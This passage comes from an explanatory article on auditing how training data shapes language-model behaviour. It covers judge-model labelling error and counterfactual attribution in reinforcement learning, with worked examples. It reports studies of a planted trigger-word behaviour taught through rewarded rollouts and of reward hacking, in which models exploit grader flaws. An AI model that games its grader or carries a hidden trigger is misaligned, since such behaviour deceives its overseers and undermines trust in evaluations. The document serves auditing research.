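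No set of prompts can rule out every failure, but an auditor can search for failures she didn't expect. Using real users' prompts, Xiao and Aranguri compared the change in the model's replies with the changes the training pairs encouraged. They grouped similar prompts and pairs and found several shifts in behavior they hadn't specified beforehand. Some were harmless, such as longer answers to greetings, and one led to the compliance fault. This method helps only if the sample contains at least a few prompts that trigger the fault. Held-back questions are another check, and they changed the conclusion about added misalignment documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

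The next objection is that a judge model may mislabel the behavior. For rare behaviors, even a small error rate matters. Suppose the judge recognizes a share $s$ of true insults and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless replies. The rate it reports is

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r).$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, true rates of 0.6% and 0.1% become reported rates of 1.53% and 1.09%, so a sixfold increase looks like an increase of about 40%. With 10,000 prompts per model, the difference shrinks from six standard errors to 2.8, even if there is no variation between training runs.

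If the auditor knows $s$ and $f$, she can solve the equation for $r$ and remove the bias, though not the extra noise. A more serious problem is that the error rates may differ between the two models. Suppose the archive makes the model's replies blunter, and the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of the harmless replies from the model trained on the archive, but only 1% of those from the other model. That alone would create a difference of about half a point, as large as the effect she is looking for.

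The best remedy is to have people check the labels without knowing which model wrote each reply. In this example the judge flags only about 260 of the 20,000 replies, so people can read them all. To find insults the judge missed, they also need to read a sample of the unflagged replies. Xiao and Aranguri compared their judge with human labels. Paulo and colleagues compared theirs with another language model and found a correlation of about 0.9, which is weaker evidence because two models can make the same mistakes.

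Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but a model can beat chance on them without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their four-option biology test, where guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Choosing between two stated actions also differs from acting in a long conversation, a limitation that Tice and colleagues acknowledge.

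The last objection is that results from small models may not carry over to large ones. The differences in influence rankings between models are good evidence for this. An auditor who ranks a forum's posts with a small model shouldn't assume that the same posts matter most to the company's large model.

Group effects may transfer across models better than rankings of individual examples. All 11 models that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned after training on the same bad advice, even though they differed on which examples mattered most. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. When they removed individual medical tokens, a model trained on unfiltered data could match the largest filtered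 model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, it needed about 1/30 of the compute, and this effect also grew with model size.

That is encouraging for capabilities, but a result about medical knowledge may not carry over to a tendency to insult people, and 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. A company could instead continue training two copies of its actual model, one with the archive in the mix and one without it. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base training had nearly the same effect on the finished model as adding them throughout, with misalignment rates of 15.2% and 13.2%. Such a test takes much less compute than retraining, but like the engineer's further training, it measures what more exposure to the archive would do now, not what the model has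 already learned from it.

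## Safety auditing of reinforcement learning: when removing one experience changes later data

So far, the auditor could remove the forum archive and leave the rest of the training data unchanged. She can't do this if the company also uses reinforcement learning, because the model then generates some of its own training data. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it determines how likely each reply is for a given prompt. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, here a prompt and the model's reply. A person, another model or an automatic test scores how good each rollout was with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch of rollouts.

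Suppose an early rollout contains an insult that the grader found funny and rewarded. To measure how this rollout affected the rate of insults, the auditor could delete it and repeat the training on the rest of the log, unchanged. Rege calls this replay. But the later rollouts came from a model that had already learned from the insult. The auditor could instead delete the rollout and let the altered model generate new data from then on. The two procedures are the same when the dataset is fixed.

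They can give very different answers here. Say the model insults users in 1% of its replies, and the rewarded insult raises this by one percentage point. In the next round, the model writes 1,000 replies, and every insult among them earns a reward and adds another point. On average, the results are:

| | Rate after round one | Insults in round two | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 2% | 20 | 22% |
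| Delete and replay | 1% | 20 | 21% |
| Delete and regenerate | 1% | 10 | 11% |

Deleting the rollout lowers the final rate by 1 point under replay and by 11 points if the model generates new data. Replay keeps all 20 later insults, although on average 10 occurred only because of the deleted rollout.

An auditor who wants to delete several rollouts, such as fifty rewarded insults from different rounds, can remove exactly those fifty from a fixed log. But if the model generates new data, deleting the first insult changes the later data, so many of the other 49 may never occur and new insults may take their place. She then needs a rule, such as never training on a rewarded insult, instead of a list.

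### The term for changes in later data

Rege's formal target gives one rollout's update a weight of $1 + \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ training is unchanged, and at $\varepsilon = -1$ the model produces the rollout but doesn't learn from it. Let $h$ be the log up to and including this rollout, and $c$ one possible continuation, meaning all the data that come later. Write $Q_\varepsilon(c \mid h)$ for the probability of that continuation and $B_\varepsilon(h, c)$ for the behavior measure of the final model. The expected final behavior is

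$$\Psi(\varepsilon) = \sum_c Q_\varepsilon(c \mid h)\, B_\varepsilon(h, c).$$

The estimand for deletion is $\Psi(-1) - \Psi(0)$. It keeps the past fixed, because changing an update can't affect existing data, and averages over everything that could happen next. In the general specification $S$, the training process $T$ must now include generating the later data.

For a small change in weight, the product rule splits the effect in two:

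$$\Psi'(0) = \underbrace{\sum_c Q_0(c \mid h)\, B_0'(h, c)}_{\text{average replay effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_c Q_0'(c \mid h)\, B_0(h, c)}_{\text{change in later data}},$$

where a prime means the derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$. In the insult example, the rate after round one is $2 + \varepsilon$ percent, and round two adds $20 + 10\varepsilon$ points on average. The replay term is therefore 1 and the later-data term is 10. The later-data term vanishes if the rollout doesn't affect which data come next, or if every continuation leads to the same final behavior.

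The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege proves this for a learner that chooses between two slot machines. Suppose machine A always pays and machine B pays 95% of the time. The learner plays A, wins, and raises its probability of choosing A from 25% to 50%. After its next win, the learner shifts toward the machine it just played, and it shifts more if it had been less likely to choose that machine.

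If the next play is fixed, giving the earlier win on A more weight slightly lowers the final preference for A, because another win on A would then shift the learner less toward A and a win on B would shift it further away. If the learner plays again, the extra weight also makes it more likely to choose A, and this effect is much larger. With a step size of 2 in the second round, Rege's formulas give an influence of −0.012 when the fixed play is replayed and +0.246 when the data are regenerated. Rege's informal explanation uses a play that pays nothing, but the proof uses a win because a play that pays nothing has no effect under this learning rule.

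The reversal depends on a large learning step. For the same kind of learner, Rege proves a bound on the gap between the two effects, provided the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choice. The bound shrinks with the square of the learning rate but grows with roughly the square of the number of remaining rounds. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as many rounds therefore leaves it roughly unchanged, so small steps alone don't guarantee that replay is safe for a long run.

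### What a fixed log can identify

More detailed logging doesn't always help. Rege constructs a case with two rounds in which the final behavior is simply the second outcome, 0 or 1. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which is 0 after the original first update and −1 if the model skips that update. The second outcome is 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\theta}},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the environment responds to the model. In the original training $\theta = 0$, so this probability is 50% for every $\gamma$. Replay shows no effect either, because a fixed second outcome always gives the same final behavior. But if the second outcome is generated anew, skipping the update changes the probability from 50% to 1.8% when $\gamma = 4$, and to 98.2% when $\gamma = -4$.

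An auditor could know how often the original process produces each possible log, and the replay effect on each one, and still not know which case she was in. She would also need to know how the environment would respond to a different model.

Recovery is possible when the model affects later data only through its replies. Prompts and rewards may depend on what has already happened, but not directly on the model's parameters. The probability of any continuation under the altered model is then its original probability multiplied by

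$$\Lambda_\varepsilon(c) = \prod_s \frac{\pi_s^{\varepsilon}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s \mid x_s)},$$

where $x_s$ is a later prompt, $a_s$ the logged reply, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_s^{\varepsilon}$ the reply probabilities of the original and altered models. Averaging the altered model's final behavior over the original continuations with these weights gives $\Psi(\varepsilon)$. The auditor also has to know the update rule and the reply probabilities, and be able to calculate the final behavior measure from the original data distribution. Finally, the original model must have had some chance of producing anything the altered one could.

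A fixed list of prompts and an unchanging automatic grader meet this condition. It may fail if staff inspect the model during training and adjust the prompts or rewards, since nobody knows what they would have done with a different model.

Even when the conditions hold, Rege's result requires the distribution of possible logs, and the company has a log of only one run. In the insult example, a log with the typical 20 insults in round two has a weight of 0.02. A log with 10 insults has a weight of about 23, but fewer than 1% of runs produce one. A single log would therefore give a very poor estimate. For a language model, the product covers every word of every later reply, so the weights are likely to be far more extreme.

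Rege also describes a compromise in which the altered model affects the data for the next $L$ rounds, after which the data follow the original process. Setting $L = 0$ gives the average replay effect, and letting $L$ cover all remaining rounds gives the full effect. The error is the sum of the later-data contributions from the rounds left out.

### How much changed data matters in practice

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by attributing only the update within one round, when the rollouts are already fixed. They found that the records most harmful to learning often had badly wrong estimates of how good an action was. Their method can help an engineer find out why a round went badly, but it doesn't measure how a rollout changed the data in later rounds.

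In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the full effect of removing one use of a training sample, including the resulting changes in later data. They derive an estimator with separate terms for changes in learning and in sampling, then compare it with a version that drops the sampling term.

In the test, the researchers trained two simulated robots for two rounds with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then removed subsets of the data and retrained with newly generated rollouts, so the attributions were compared with a counterfactual in which later data could also change. For the first robot, the linear datamodeling score was 0.192 with the sampling term and 0.191 without it. For the second, it was 0.218 in both cases. TracIn scored 0.055 for the first robot and 0.138 for the second.

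Liu and colleagues conclude that changed sampling contributed only marginally, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. Both versions explain little of the variation between subsets, and the sampling term is estimated from a limited number of rollouts. If that estimate is poor, adding it won't improve the score even when the real effect is large. Two rounds also leave little time for feedback to build up. They say the result may not hold in every setting and leave open the question of when sampling effects dominate.

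### BehaviorTrace

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a language model a planted behavior. The model is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the behavior is answering prompts that contain the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT".

Nautiyal first taught the model this link with ten examples, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". Attribution should find the rollouts that received this bonus. After three runs that differed only in their random seed, the model produced the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

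BehaviorTrace, the evaluation software released with the paper, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and compares it with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". It also ranks the data by gradient size alone, which contains no information about the behavior. If N rollouts were boosted, the step-level figures below give the share of the top N that are boosted. The reply-level figures are AUCs for ranking replies with the word above replies without it in the same group, after correcting for fluency.

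| Test | Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Gradient direction | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Training steps | Gradient size | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Training steps | Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Single replies | Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Single replies | Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Single replies | Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

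Differences in gradient size appear to explain the good step-level scores. When all replies in a GRPO group earn the same reward, the group contributes no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with boosted rollouts often had larger gradients. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. All rollouts in a step shared one score, so the rankings couldn't separate boosted rollouts from others in the same step.

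The results for single replies were unstable. With a second set of replies from the same seed-1 model, the AUC for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526. Fluency was also a problem, because 82% to 93% of replies at this stage contained the word, and those without it often had low probability under the model. Before the correction, ranking replies by their average log probability did at least as well as any gradient method.

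The more promising result is that, in all three runs, the gradient for the trigger word alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from replies containing the word. This suggests scoring the relevant words instead of whole replies, but Nautiyal tested only one artificial word in one small model.

None of these scores estimates the effect of regenerating later data. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one update, so the step-level test is closer to a fixed-log question. The reply-level test doesn't delete anything from the log. The log stored hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so Nautiyal had to generate new replies from a saved model. The test therefore measures whether a score can find replies that contain the word, which may not be the replies the model learned it from.

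The causal evidence comes from retraining in an earlier, similar setup, where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate on the test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. This is good evidence that the boosted rollouts mattered as a group. But Nautiyal doesn't say whether the later rollouts stayed fixed or came from the altered model, so it's unclear which counterfactual these figures measure.

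### What the log supports and what needs new training

The auditor can use a stored log to see which insults earned rewards and when insults became common. She can also measure a replay effect if the log contains the full text rather than just hashes, along with the rewards and order of updates, and if the company kept a checkpoint and the training settings.

Replay is also the right counterfactual for a repair that reuses stored data. In Liu and colleagues' RINSE method, the company trains for up to five rounds, drops the rollouts that seem most harmful, then returns to the starting checkpoint and trains on the rest. Across six simulated tasks, RINSE needed an average of 42.8% fewer rollouts to match ordinary training.

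However, a small replay effect doesn't show that a rollout was harmless. A rise in insults after the rollout doesn't prove that the rollout caused it either, since insults might have become more common anyway. Measuring the full effect requires new training runs unless the conditions for recovery hold and there are enough logs.

The auditor should start several copies from the checkpoint just before the model learned from the rollout. Some copies learn from it and others skip it, and each then generates its own data under the same rules for prompts and rewards. The auditor needs new runs of both kinds because the original run is only one random draw. In the insult example, the difference between one run of each kind averages 11 points, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. Averaging ten runs of each kind reduces the standard deviation to about 1.7.

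Such tests take a lot of compute. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. They recorded 325 training runs of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Even runs with the same training recipe differed in when hacking reached half of the rollouts.

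They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict this point for new recipes with the larger one. Its median predictions were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. The simulator generates new outcomes after each update, so it addresses the regenerated-data question. But it records only whether a reply is correct, hacked or something else, and the main tests changed whole recipes instead of deleting one rollout. An auditor could use a simulator like this to decide which training runs to carry out, but would still need those runs to measure a rollout's effect.
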